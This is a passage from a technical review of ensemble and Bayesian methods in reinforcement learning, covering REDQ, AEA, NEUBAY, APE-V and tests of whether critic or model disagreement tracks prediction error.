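where δ is again the average gap between two critics. REDQ with M = 2 corresponds on average to a fixed κ_target of −0.5. AEA learns this number during training and learns a separate one, κ_policy, for the estimate that the policy follows. Negative values mean pessimism and positive values optimism.

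The rule for κ_target compares each training target with the critics' current estimate. κ_target rises a little if most targets in a batch are lower than the estimates and falls if most are higher. The rule for κ_policy moves the policy's estimate towards the targets in the same way.

AEA had higher average returns than REDQ on 10 of 14 tasks, although many differences were small. The largest difference was on a task in which Hopper has to stand, where AEA scored 935 and REDQ 109. REDQ was slightly ahead on Ant, Humanoid and Walker2d. The learned κ_target became negative, while the learned κ_policy usually stayed near zero or became positive. This supports REDQ's design, which uses some pessimism in the targets but doesn't penalise the policy for choosing actions that the critics disagree about.

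Werge and colleagues also prove that AEA's target becomes unbiased and its variance shrinks as the ensemble grows, whereas the variance of REDQ's target stays fixed because it uses only two critics at a time. They acknowledge that the proofs assume independent errors and idealised, very wide networks. The learning rule also has no access to the true return. If every estimate is 10 too high, the targets are 9.9 too high at γ = 0.99, so comparing the two reveals only a hundredth of the error. Lower variance may not explain AEA's results, since averaging over all pairs reduced the variance of REDQ's target but lowered its return on Ant.

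### Whether online learning still needs large ensembles

A large ensemble isn't necessary for strong performance on the usual simulated robots. DroQ matched REDQ using only two critics, CrossQ surpassed it using normalisation, and the strongest recent methods rely on well-regularised networks. REDQ is therefore unlikely to have succeeded because its ten critics were especially good at locating errors. Its ensemble mainly made critic training stable, which newer methods can do with less computation.

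Ensembles remain common, however. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) lists ensembles, high update-to-data ratios and normalisation as standard parts of modern systems, which often combine all three. REDQ was also the strongest existing method in Werge and colleagues' tests, but they did not compare it with CrossQ, BRO or XQC. It is therefore less certain whether a large ensemble would still improve critics that are already well normalised than whether such critics can do without one.

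## The case for training without a penalty

REDQ's policy can try actions that its critics disagree about because each attempt produces new training data. An offline policy gets no new data during training, but it observes the results of its actions once it is running. Bayesian offline reinforcement learning uses that feedback. It treats disagreement as a sign that several environments fit the dataset, and it trains a policy to do well on average across them and to adapt as it identifies which one it is in.

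### The average case and the worst case

Let m be a possible environment, meaning a complete set of rules for next states and rewards, and let J(π, m) be the return of policy π in it. Many environments fit a limited dataset. They agree about the recorded actions and differ elsewhere. Ni and colleagues contrast two ways to choose a policy:

- worst case: maximise minₘ J(π, m)
- average case: maximise Eₘ[ J(π, m) ]

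The average weights each environment by how plausible it is given the data. In practice, each dynamics model in an ensemble serves as one possible environment, with equal weight. An uncertainty penalty like MOPO's is a softer version of the worst case. Averaging isn't optimistic, since an action that does badly in most models still gets a low value.

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) proved in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* that the policy that maximises average return across possible environments generally depends on earlier transitions as well as the current state. Those transitions may help identify which environment the policy is in, which cannot be determined from the current state alone. In some problems, every policy that uses only the current state has a far lower average return, however pessimistic it is.

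### A bandit with an untried arm

A bandit is a decision problem in which the state never changes and an agent repeatedly picks one of a few actions, called arms. Suppose the agent has 100 picks. Arm A appears thousands of times in the dataset and always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B never appears. Half the models in the ensemble predict that B always gives 0.9, and the other half predict that it always gives 0.1. B's lower confidence bound is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so a penalised policy stays with A.

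| Policy | Return if B pays 0.9 | Return if B pays 0.1 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always B | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Try B once, then keep the better arm | 90 | 49.6 | 69.8 |

The adaptive policy risks 0.4 to gain 40. Neither memory nor averaging alone would produce this behaviour. A worst-case policy with memory would still avoid B to save the 0.4, and averaging without memory gives no reason to prefer either fixed choice, because both average 50.

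With n picks left, B is worth trying if the chance that it is the better arm exceeds 1/(n + 1). This threshold is about 1% with 100 picks left and 50% with one, so information is worth more the longer the policy can use it.

Ni and colleagues ran a noisier version, with a dataset of 1,000 picks of an arm that gave a reward half the time and none of the other arm. The ensemble's disagreement was about ten times larger for the untried arm, and a large enough penalty kept the policy on the familiar arm in every test. The unpenalised policy, which had memory, collected slightly less reward when the untried arm was worse and much more when it was better.

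An ensemble's predictions for an untried arm come largely from random starting weights, so the odds it assigns are partly accidental. That matters little here, because trying the arm does little harm, but it could be a serious problem when a bad outcome does a lot of damage.

### Adapting during an episode

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the argument with a driver whose data come mostly from main roads and include a few trips on shorter side streets. A pessimistic policy stays on the main roads, while an adaptive policy tries a side street and turns back if the traffic is bad. In their second example, a picture indicates which of a room's four doors is unlocked. A policy without memory that misreads the picture can keep pushing the same locked door for the whole episode.

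The APE-V algorithm adapts by reweighting an ensemble of critics. Every critic starts an episode with the same weight. After each real transition, the algorithm multiplies critic k's weight by exp(−eₖ²), where eₖ is the gap between the critic's estimate and the reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next state, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two critics have gaps of 0.5 and 2, their weights move from 50% each to about 98% and 2%. The policy receives the weights as an extra input and is trained to maximise the weighted average of the critics' estimates for many different weightings.

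In the locked-door task, APE-V often succeeded when only one critic had read the picture correctly. A policy trained on the lower confidence bound did poorly in such cases, because the critics that misjudged the correct door lowered its estimated value. After training on 1,000 mazes, APE-V solved 79% of new mazes, compared with 75% for the conservative version. After training on 200, it solved 31%, compared with 23%.

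The gains on D4RL were smaller. APE-V scored 90.3 to SAC-N's 87.9 on walker2d-medium, but 98.5 to SAC-N's 101.8 on hopper-medium-replay. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement "relatively minor" and suspect that these datasets rarely leave several clearly different possibilities open. They trained the D4RL critics with SAC-N, so this experiment tested adaptation combined with a penalty rather than as a replacement for one.

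### A proof that averaging can win

Ni and colleagues compare the two objectives using a coverage ratio,

C(π, m) = (m's mean squared error where π goes) / (m's mean squared error on the recorded data),

where error is the total variation distance between the model and the true environment. A high ratio means that the model is wrong in places the policy visits but the data hardly reveal. The worst-case analysis uses the highest ratio of any plausible model. The Bayesian analysis averages the numerator and the denominator over the models before dividing.

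Suppose one model has a squared error of 0.01 everywhere. A second is exactly right on the recorded data but has a squared error of 0.5 where the policy goes. The second model's ratio is infinite, so the worst-case ratio is too. If the second model has a weight of 1%, the Bayesian ratio is 0.0149/0.0099, or about 1.5.

Their Theorem 1 concerns the true returns of the two resulting policies. For γ above 1/2, there are a dataset and a set of models for which, with some positive probability, the average-case policy earns more than the worst-case policy by at least

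(8 r_max/(1 − γ)²) · √( ln(|M|/δ) / |D| ) · ( √C_worst − √C_Bayes ).

Here |D| is the number of recorded transitions, |M| is the number of models, and δ is the probability in question. C_worst is the worst-case policy's ratio, and C_Bayes is the larger of the Bayesian ratios for the truly best policy and the average-case policy. The advantage is most likely when the dataset is small or lacks the actions a good policy would take.

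The theorem assumes that the true environment is one of the models with positive weight, and it shows only that such cases exist. The proof uses a two-armed bandit whose better arm is extremely rare in the data. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the data-collecting policy in the proof chooses that arm at most once in 6.4 billion picks. Experiments are needed to show how often averaging helps on ordinary datasets.

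### How NEUBAY keeps long rollouts usable

NEUBAY applies the average-case objective to robot control. Ideally it would simulate whole episodes, but model errors compound. Stopping after a few steps, as MOPO does, limits these errors but makes the training target depend mostly on the critic's estimate of the last state, which may be inflated without a penalty. After H steps, that estimate has a weight of γᴴ. At γ = 0.99, the weight is 95% after 5 steps and 8% after 256.

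NEUBAY therefore needs long rollouts, and several design choices keep them usable:

- **Layer normalisation in the dynamics models.** This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so total drift grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Without it, predicted states diverged after about ten steps in a test on HalfCheetah. The limit prevents runaway predictions but does not make them correct.
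- **One model per rollout.** Ni and colleagues train 128 models and keep the 100 that best predict held-out data. Unlike MOPO, NEUBAY uses the same model throughout a rollout, so the policy can learn to recognise which environment it is in.
- **Memory.** The policy and the critic use recurrent networks, which carry a summary of earlier transitions forward, for up to 1,000 steps. Rollouts start at any point in a recorded trajectory, and the policy receives everything that came before. The part of the network that reads the history learns much more slowly than the rest, because small changes to it can build up over a long sequence.
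- **More weight on real data.** Recorded transitions usually supply 50% to 95% of the training loss. Earlier penalised methods often used 5%.

NEUBAY cut off rollouts when disagreement exceeded the highest level in the dataset, but rollouts could still be long. On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts reached 256 to 1,000 steps.

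### Where NEUBAY wins and loses

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. Besides D4RL, they used NeoRL, a similar benchmark whose data come from less random policies and so cover fewer actions. These are the average scores beside those of the best conservative model-based method:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D4RL robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
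| NeoRL robots (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Robotic hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze (6) | 28.9 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY trailed overall on every benchmark, so the case for it depends on its results with particular kinds of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality data, such as recordings of random actions. With medium-quality data, it was among the best on 5 of 7 datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage.

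NEUBAY made large gains on some datasets. It scored 106.4 on walker2d-medium, where the previous best was 95.5. On pen-cloned, a robotic hand dataset that mixes human demonstrations with an imitation policy's attempts, it scored 91.3, compared with 74.1 for the best earlier model-based method. ReBRAC, a conservative method without a dynamics model, scored 102.8 on the same dataset.

NEUBAY also lost by large margins on some datasets. On hopper-medium, it scored 54.2 and MoMo scored 110.8. On pen-human, it scored 20.8, while plain imitation scored 71.0 and ReBRAC scored 103.2. On the two largest AntMaze datasets, it scored 0 and 0.5, while LEQ scored about 59 and 60.

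The success on low-quality data fits the bandit argument, since the best actions are missing from such datasets. The failures on narrow data are harder to explain this way, because narrow data leave much uncertain and should give an adaptive policy plenty to discover. Ni and colleagues suggest that the ensemble may represent the possible environments too poorly in these cases. If so, averaging needs a better ensemble when there are the fewest data to train one.

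They also changed one component at a time. The last two columns leave out datasets on which every setting scored near zero:

| Version | D4RL robots | NeoRL robots | Robotic hand (3) | AntMaze (4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| Policy without memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 models in place of 100 | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| Rollouts end at the 90th percentile of disagreement | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
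| Disagreement penalty, weight 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |

Removing NEUBAY's memory lowered its score by about four points on the D4RL robots and raised it slightly on NeoRL. Adapting during an episode therefore explains little of its performance on these robots. Long rollouts matter far more, because ending them early ruined most scores. Memory was essential in AntMaze, but the policy there cannot see the exact goal position, so it may need memory even in a perfectly known maze.

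### What "without conservatism" means

Ni and colleagues define explicit conservatism as deliberately adding pessimism to offline policy learning. They exclude general techniques from online learning that counter overestimation, so NEUBAY keeps REDQ's critics and training target, which already make the estimates somewhat low.

NEUBAY also still uses ensemble disagreement, but to decide how much of a simulated episode the policy learns from, rather than to lower the value of uncertain actions. The large share of real data, which Ni and colleagues describe as a softened regulariser, further restrains the policy. NEUBAY's results are thus evidence against subtracting a penalty, but they do not show that a method can ignore uncertainty, since the algorithm depends on disagreement to determine when to stop relying on a model.

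### Other Bayesian methods from 2026

Two papers with the same first author, Hongqiang Lin, use beliefs about dynamics models in opposite ways. The first, *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), introduces PSPO, an algorithm that draws models at random to simulate transitions and does not penalise disagreement. It weights each model in proportion to exp(−βF), where F is the mean squared gap between the critic's estimate and the training target that the model implies. If the critic's estimate is 10 and three models imply targets of 10, 10.5 and 14, their weights with β = 1 are about 56%, 44% and 0%.

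The score F gives a model more weight when it agrees with the critic, without comparing the model's prediction with the recorded next state. An error in the critic can therefore increase the weight of models that share it. PSPO also still uses a different kind of penalty, for departing from a reference policy. It outperformed leading methods on standard benchmarks, but its policy has no memory, so in the bandit above it would average 50 whichever arm it chose.

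The second paper, *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026), keeps the pessimism. Its method, PhyB, draws N models, selects the k whose predicted next states have the lowest values, and weights them in proportion to exp(−q/λ), where q is the value of a model's predicted next state. Suppose four models give values of 10, 8, 5 and 3. With k = 2 and λ = 2, PhyB gives the last two models weights of 27% and 73%, for a weighted average of 3.5. The plain average of all four is 6.5, and the worst case is 3.

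Setting k = 1 gives the worst case, which they consider too conservative, and a larger k relaxes it. They also prove that the policy's estimated return exceeds its true return by at most λγ ln(k)/(1 − γ) on average. Like NEUBAY's theorem, this result requires the ensemble to contain the true dynamics.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) make the broadest argument for adaptive policies in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Developers of robots and language models often keep training a policy once it is in use. If offline training has pushed the probability of an untried action close to zero, later learning may never find that action, even if it is good. The researchers want benchmarks to measure returns over several episodes, so that a method gets credit for what it learns in the first episode. Existing benchmarks rarely do this, so they may undervalue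 exploration. Ni, Jain and colleagues also concede that some conservatism may still be necessary.

### When the first mistake is costly

Defenders of pessimism can reply that a policy can learn from a mistake only if the episode continues afterward. In the bandit, trying the worse arm lowered the return by 0.4. Suppose instead that B either gives a reward of 0.9 every time or breaks the machine on the first attempt, which ends the episode with a return of zero and leaves no chance to use the memory of what happened. Trying B returns 90 or nothing, while staying with A returns 50, so an average-case policy tries B if the estimated chance of success is above 56%. At 70%, trying B returns 63 on average but breaks the machine 30% of the time, so the owner of a single expensive robot may well prefer the certain 50.

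A Bayesian can answer that the reward should include the damage. If a broken machine counts as −100, trying B earns 33 on average, and the policy stays with A without a penalty for disagreement. That works only if the designers can put a number on the damage and the models predict it. If the dataset contains no breakages, the models may all predict that B is safe. A disagreement penalty would not prevent this mistake either, but a rule that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions would. Ni and colleagues accept part of the objection and suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical.

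Hopper has a mild version of the problem, because an episode ends when the robot falls. Adding a penalty roughly doubled NEUBAY's score on hopper-medium and on hopper-random, where it rose from 24.5 to 48.2. But NEUBAY without a penalty scored highest of all the methods compared on hopper-medium-replay (110.6) and hopper-medium-expert (114.8), where the robot can fall just as easily. A penalty seems to help when a fall ends the episode and the data are also poor or narrow.

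The same preference for averages affects how one compares the scores. On walker2d-medium, NEUBAY averaged 106.4 with a standard deviation of 23.0 across training runs, while VIPO averaged 93.1 with a standard deviation of 1.8. Someone who can train and deploy only one policy might reasonably choose VIPO.

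## Does disagreement rise where predictions are wrong?

SAC-N, EDAC, MOReL and even NEUBAY assume that ensemble members disagree most where their predictions are wrong. Tests on dynamics models support this fairly well, though less well in the situations that matter most. There is less evidence for critics, because measuring a critic's error requires running the policy from each state to find the true return.

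### The error that disagreement misses

Let q be the true value of an action, Qⱼ the estimate of critic j, and Q̄ the mean of N critics. Each critic's error is the sum of Q̄ − q, which is the same for every critic, and Qⱼ − Q̄, which is its own deviation from the mean. Squaring this sum and averaging over the critics gives

(1/N) Σⱼ (Qⱼ − q)² = (Q̄ − q)² + (1/N) Σⱼ (Qⱼ − Q̄)².

The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The last term is the variance of the estimates, or the square of their standard deviation, and an algorithm can calculate it without knowing q. The total also includes the squared error of the mean, but disagreement contains no information about it.

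Suppose three critics value an action at 10.2, 10.0 and 9.8, and its true value is 4. Their average squared error is 36.03, of which 36 is the squared error of their mean and 0.03 is their variance. Their standard deviation is 0.16, and their minimum is 9.8. A lower confidence bound would have to subtract about 37 standard deviations from the mean to reach the true value. Taking the minimum of 500 independent critics subtracts about three.

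*Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) proves the same limit for the minimum, using the proof checker Lean. The minimum equals the mean minus a deduction that depends only on the differences between the critics' estimates, so the deduction stays the same if every estimate rises by 6.

Critics can also disagree widely when their mean is nearly right. Werge and colleagues divide the mean's error into a systematic bias and noise that averages to zero over random starts and training runs. If ten critics have no bias and independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, their mean is typically off by only about 0.6. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to the mean's error only if the bias also tends to be larger where the critics disagree more. That is plausible, since a lack of data can cause both, but it does not follow from the formula.

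Disagreement seems to capture the part of the error that varies between training runs. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the gap between SAC's two critics early in training with the differences between the critics of ten separate runs. Across 18 simulated control tasks, the early gap predicted how far the runs differed, with an R² of 0.77. Some of this relationship may arise because tasks with larger values have larger differences of both kinds. Comparing runs also can't reveal errors that all ten share.

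### Why ensemble members make the same mistakes

Ensemble members trained on the same data can all make the same error when that data is unrepresentative by chance. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, but it appears only three times in the dataset, each time with a reward of 10. Every critic will estimate about 10, although the true average is 5. Giving each critic a different random sample of the data does not help, because every recorded reward for the action is 10. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a policy trained to maximise value favours actions that happened to turn out well. The problem therefore affects recorded actions as well as unfamiliar ones.

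Networks with the same architecture also tend to make similar predictions where they have no data. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks to fit a wavy one-dimensional function from three tight clusters of 50 points. The networks started with different parameters, and each weighted the data points differently at random, but they still largely agreed in the gaps between the clusters.

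Diaz-Bone and colleagues restored the disagreement by adding a fixed random function, made of cosine waves, to each network. During training, each network learns to cancel that function at the data points, but the function remains elsewhere. Disagreement then grows with distance from the data, at a rate that depends on a length scale the researchers choose. As with EDAC, some of the disagreement therefore reflects a design choice about how quickly predictions become unreliable.

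Shared errors are most dangerous in regions missing from the dataset, because no data there corrects them. If a Hopper dataset contains no falls, every dynamics model has learned only from an upright robot, and all of them may wrongly predict that the robot recovers from a deep lean. Critics trained towards a shared target also share any error in that target.

Adding members to an ensemble does not remove errors of this kind. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) varied the number of dynamics models in an ensemble. With more models, some uncertainty measures followed the true error more closely and others less closely, depending on the robot and the dataset.

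### Testing penalties against the simulator

Lu and colleagues also ran the most thorough test of whether uncertainty penalties track model error. They compared six penalties, all calculated from ensembles like MOPO's:

- **Largest predicted standard deviation**, which MOPO uses.
- **Largest gap between two members' predicted means**, which MOReL uses.
- **Ensemble standard deviation.** This combines the spread of the members' means with the noise that they predict.
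- **Ensemble variance**, which is the square of that standard deviation.
- **Log-likelihood variance.** One member generates a next state, every member calculates how probable that state is, and the penalty is the variance of the logarithms of these probabilities.
- **Leave-one-out divergence.** This measures how much one randomly chosen member's predicted distribution differs from the combined prediction of the others.

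The ensemble standard deviation reflects both disagreement between models and the uncertainty each model predicts, so it responds to warning signs that MOPO's or MOReL's measure can miss. In the earlier example of four models predicting a robot's velocity, it is 1.12 when the models confidently contradict each other and 2 when they agree on an uncertain prediction.

Lu and colleagues first tested the penalty on data from unfamiliar policies, by training models on one D4RL dataset and evaluating them on the other datasets for the same robot. For each transition, they compared the penalty with the squared error of the predicted next state.

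The second test used the situations that arise when a policy exploits a model:

1. They trained policies inside the model without a penalty, starting from four random seeds.
2. They compared each policy's return in the model with its true return, and kept the five policies that the model overrated most.
3. They ran these policies in the model and recorded every penalty at every step.
4. They loaded each imagined state and action into the simulator, which calculated the true next state.

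The table shows the Spearman rank correlation between penalty and error. It is 1 if the penalty puts all the predictions in the same order as their errors, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The figures are averages over all the datasets for each robot, with 12 seeds:

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
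| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest predicted std. dev. (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap between means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble std. dev. | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first four penalties are clearly informative about model error. The log-likelihood variance was almost useless on HalfCheetah and the leave-one-out divergence was weak everywhere, so using an ensemble does not guarantee a good penalty. Lu and colleagues suggest that both measures depend too much on the exact shape of the predicted distributions.

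### Why the drop on HalfCheetah matters

On HalfCheetah, the ensemble standard deviation accounted for about 67% of the variation in error rank on the other datasets, but only 37% for the exploiting policies. The second figure matters more because training a policy inside a model moves it towards states where the model's predictions are too optimistic, whereas the other datasets contain states that some other policy happened to visit. A penalty that works on ordinary data can therefore fail in the states where it is needed. Lu and colleagues conclude that HalfCheetah needs better penalties, although the correlation on Hopper did not fall.

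The test may overstate how well the penalties work. The exploiting policies were trained without a penalty, so their training did not favour errors that a penalty would miss. But if the model overrates two manoeuvres equally and the ensemble disagrees about only one of them, training with a penalty pushes the policy towards the other. The remaining errors are then the ones that the ensemble cannot detect. Repeating the experiment with penalised policies would show how much this lowers the correlation.

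Both tests also measure errors in the predicted state, and how much these errors affect the return depends on the task. A wrong joint angle may barely change the return, while a small error can change it greatly if it affects whether Hopper is predicted to fall. A penalty can rank state errors well and still miss the ones that raise the predicted return most.

### Model error or distance from the data?

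If penalties only made policies cautious, the penalties should rise with distance from the recorded data, whether or not the model was accurate there. Lu and colleagues tested this with the same exploiting policies, measuring the distance from each imagined state-action pair to the nearest recorded one.

Model errors usually appeared as short spikes. Longer rollouts had larger errors on average, but an individual rollout could have a very wrong prediction at one step and accurate ones soon afterwards. Lu and colleagues therefore treated the steps with the largest errors as events to detect, and did the same for the steps farthest from the data. The table shows how well the ensemble standard deviation detected each kind of event. The score is the probability that the penalty is higher at a randomly chosen event than at a randomly chosen other step, so guessing would score 0.5:

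| Steps counted as events | Large model error | Far from the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Top 5% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The penalty tracked model error more closely than it tracked distance from the recorded data, especially for less extreme events. MOPO's and MOReL's measures showed the same pattern. In one Hopper rollout, the model made a large error close to the data, and elsewhere it predicted accurately at states far from it, so a rule based on distance would get both cases wrong.

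This is good evidence that penalties provide more than caution. It also helps explain how a model-based method can do better than the policies that collected its dataset, since the learned policy can benefit from unfamiliar states where the model remains accurate. But the result depends partly on the measure of distance. Straight-line distance does not account for which changes in a robot's state affect its movement, so a better measure of unfamiliarity might match the penalty more closely.

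The same experiment shows that a hard threshold could cause many false alarms. When only the worst 1% of errors counted as events, the penalty (the ensemble standard deviation) had an average precision of 0.25. This means that roughly a quarter of the steps it flagged were real events, averaged over possible thresholds, compared with 1% for random flagging.

### Ranking errors and getting their size right

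A penalty can rank errors correctly and still be far from proportional to them. Suppose three predictions have errors of 1, 2 and 10 and penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The rank correlation is perfect, but no single penalty weight makes all three penalties match the errors. A weight of 10 matches the first two but raises the third penalty only to 3. A weight of about 33 matches the third but raises the others to 3.3 and 6.6.

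The size of the penalty matters because the policy is trained on the predicted reward minus the penalty. MOPO's guarantee also requires the penalty to be at least as large as the model error, and a penalty can rank errors correctly but still be too small.

Lu and colleagues used the Pearson correlation to measure how closely penalty and error followed a straight line. For the ensemble standard deviation on HalfCheetah, the correlation was 0.64 on the other datasets and 0.52 for the exploiting policies. The corresponding values on Hopper were 0.56 and 0.55. MOPO's measure had a rank correlation of 0.71 on Hopper's other datasets but a Pearson correlation of only 0.41. Many of its values were bunched near the top of its range, so it did little to distinguish large errors from very large ones.

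Simple transformations can change the sizes of penalties without changing their order. Squaring penalties of 1, 2 and 3 gives 1, 4 and 9, so the largest is nine times the smallest instead of three times. An ensemble's variance is the square of its standard deviation, and which of the two worked better as a penalty varied between robots.

### Calibrating disagreement on held-out data

Upadhyay's UNIQ divides the ensemble's disagreement by L, a limit on the ensemble's errors. L comes from conformal prediction, a method for finding a level that new errors will rarely exceed. The errors are the residuals |r + γ V̄(s′) − V̄(s)| on a held-out 20% of the recorded transitions, where V̄ is the ensemble's mean estimate of a state's value. L is set so that a chosen share of the residuals, 1 − δ, do not exceed it. With 99 residuals and δ = 10%, L is the 90th smallest.

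A new transition from the same source then has a residual of at most L with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed. But it applies to recorded behaviour, and a new policy may visit states that the dataset hardly covers.

The guarantee also concerns residuals, which are a poor substitute for errors in value because an error that all the estimates share barely affects them. AEA's comparison of targets with estimates has the same limitation. Upadhyay extends the guarantee to disagreement by assuming that disagreement and residuals rise together in unfamiliar states, which is close to what a calibration method would need to establish.

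Dividing by L cannot improve the ranking of states, because L is the same for every state. Upadhyay calls it a global rescaling and claims no guarantee for individual states. The rescaling can still keep the overall penalty from being too large or too small. On hopper-medium-replay, UNIQ scored 59.3 with the rescaling and 16.1 without it.

Another result from the same experiment casts doubt on the value of disagreement. UNIQ averaged 59.4 over four datasets with three ensemble members, and 59.1 with one. With only one member, the standard deviation is zero in every state, so there is nothing to calibrate. With five members, the average dropped to 47.2, mostly because hopper-medium-replay fell to 16.8. Upadhyay attributes that drop to greater disagreement, which made the penalty too large.

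These comparisons used one seed and are very noisy. UNIQ averaged 101.6 on hopper-medium-replay in the main results, compared with 59.3 here. The comparisons provide little evidence that calibrated disagreement helps, but they do not rule it out.

### Allowing for errors that two critics share

*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses shared errors in an online method. To calculate a training target, it ranks several possible next actions by the mean of two critics' estimates minus a multiple of the gap between those estimates. A third critic helps choose among the highest-ranked actions. It also checks the chosen action's value, which cannot exceed the mean of the first two critics' estimates.

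The length of the shortlist depends on how certain the ranking is. If the gaps between the critics are d₁ for the leading action and dⱼ for another, the uncertainty of the comparison is

√( (d₁² + dⱼ²)/4 + 2ε² ).

Here ε is a minimum uncertainty, set to 0.05 in a controlled test. Even if the critics agree exactly about both actions, the uncertainty is still about 0.07, so CARE-VI does not treat agreement as proof. The minimum makes the method slower to discard alternatives, but because it is the same for every action, it cannot show which estimate contains an error shared by the critics.

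The controlled test shows both what disagreement can achieve and where it stops working. Zou and colleagues gave each action a between −1 and 1 a true value of 1 − a², so the best action is 0. They then made the first critic overestimate actions near 0.55 by up to 0.45, and the second by up to 0.225. Without the small random noise that they also added, the estimates are:

| Action | True value | First critic | Second critic | Mean | Mean minus gap |
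| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.81 |

Ranking actions by the mean of the critics' estimates puts the wrong action first, but subtracting the gap between the estimates corrects the order. Over 300 runs, the top action ranked this way was much closer to the best one than the top action using the first critic alone. The correction works because the critics' errors differ in size. If both had overestimated action 0.55 by 0.45, the gap would be zero and the penalised score would be 1.15, so the wrong action would rank first.

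Using the third critic to value the chosen action kept the average bias near zero, whereas reusing the first critic's estimate gave a persistent overestimate. But Zou and colleagues had placed the third critic's error elsewhere, near −0.55. In the full algorithm, all three critics train towards the same target, so the third may share the errors it is meant to catch.

CARE-VI had the highest average return in all 12 combinations of three base algorithms and four simulated robots, with three seeds each. Replacing its disagreement-based ranking and variable shortlist with a ranking by the mean and a fixed shortlist lowered returns by 4.4% on average. This comparison does not separate the effects of the minimum uncertainty and the disagreement penalty.

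### Comparing critics with true returns

Most tests of critic disagreement check whether it is higher for unfamiliar data, which is easier than measuring the critics' errors. Nikulin and colleagues, for example, compared disagreement on random and recorded actions. Deng and colleagues trained critics on medium-replay datasets and found that disagreement was generally higher on expert data, most clearly on HalfCheetah. These results show that disagreement can detect unfamiliar data, but the critics might still be right about some unfamiliar actions and wrong about familiar ones.

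Deng and colleagues also found that disagreement can become unstable. On hopper-medium, a dataset collected by a single policy, it rose rapidly early in training and then swung between very large values. Disagreement settled and slowly declined when they added an imitation term, which kept the policy near the recorded actions at first and gradually faded. The data were the same in both cases, so disagreement on narrow datasets depends heavily on which actions the policy proposes during training, as well as on what the data leave uncertain.

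Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared disagreement with actual value errors. They froze a partly trained SAC policy on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged robot run, and trained only the critics for two million steps. They then chose 120 test states per task, from common to very unusual. For each state, they averaged the returns of 16 runs of the frozen policy and compared the result with the critics' estimate.

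How the critics trained strongly affected how well disagreement matched the errors. Each critic included a fixed random function g, like those in the one-dimensional test. With ordinary training, the learned part of the critic behaves as if the reward were

r + γ g(s′, a′) − g(s, a),

so random differences between values of g enter as noise in the reward. Diaz-Bone and colleagues avoided this by dividing the work among three networks. One learns values from the real rewards, another cancels g in the states that the policy visits, and the last carries any remaining disagreement back to earlier states. On the pole-balancing task, disagreement then correlated more closely with the true error at every length scale they tried, and it also detected unfamiliar states better.

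This shows that critic disagreement can track true error, but using an ensemble does not guarantee that it will do so well. The test did not include a plain ensemble like SAC-N's. Its policy was also frozen, so it could not shift toward actions where the critics shared the same errors. Lu and colleagues saw the correlation fall on HalfCheetah when the policy could shift in this way.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a deduction that is too large. Their task was to decide how long buses should wait at stops to stay evenly spaced, with random traffic and passenger arrivals. They trained ten critics online, using either the minimum or the mean of the critics in the shared target and keeping everything else the same. With the minimum, the critics underestimated the true return by 673 on average. With the mean, they overestimated it by 16, so the deduction caused by the critics' disagreement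 was far larger than the error it was supposed to correct. The policy trained with the mean also earned more reward in all three training runs.

In a separate test on four simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues compared critics' estimates with the returns that followed. For all six algorithms, the mean estimate was slightly more accurate than the minimum or the mean minus a disagreement penalty. SAC's average error, for example, was 43.0 with the mean and 43.3 with the minimum. This is weak evidence against the penalty, because they had rescaled the estimates to match the average and spread of the true returns. That removed any general overestimate, the main error a penalty could have corrected. The data also came from one training run per algorithm and covered only actions that the finished policies took, where critics have the most training data.

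## Shared or separate training targets

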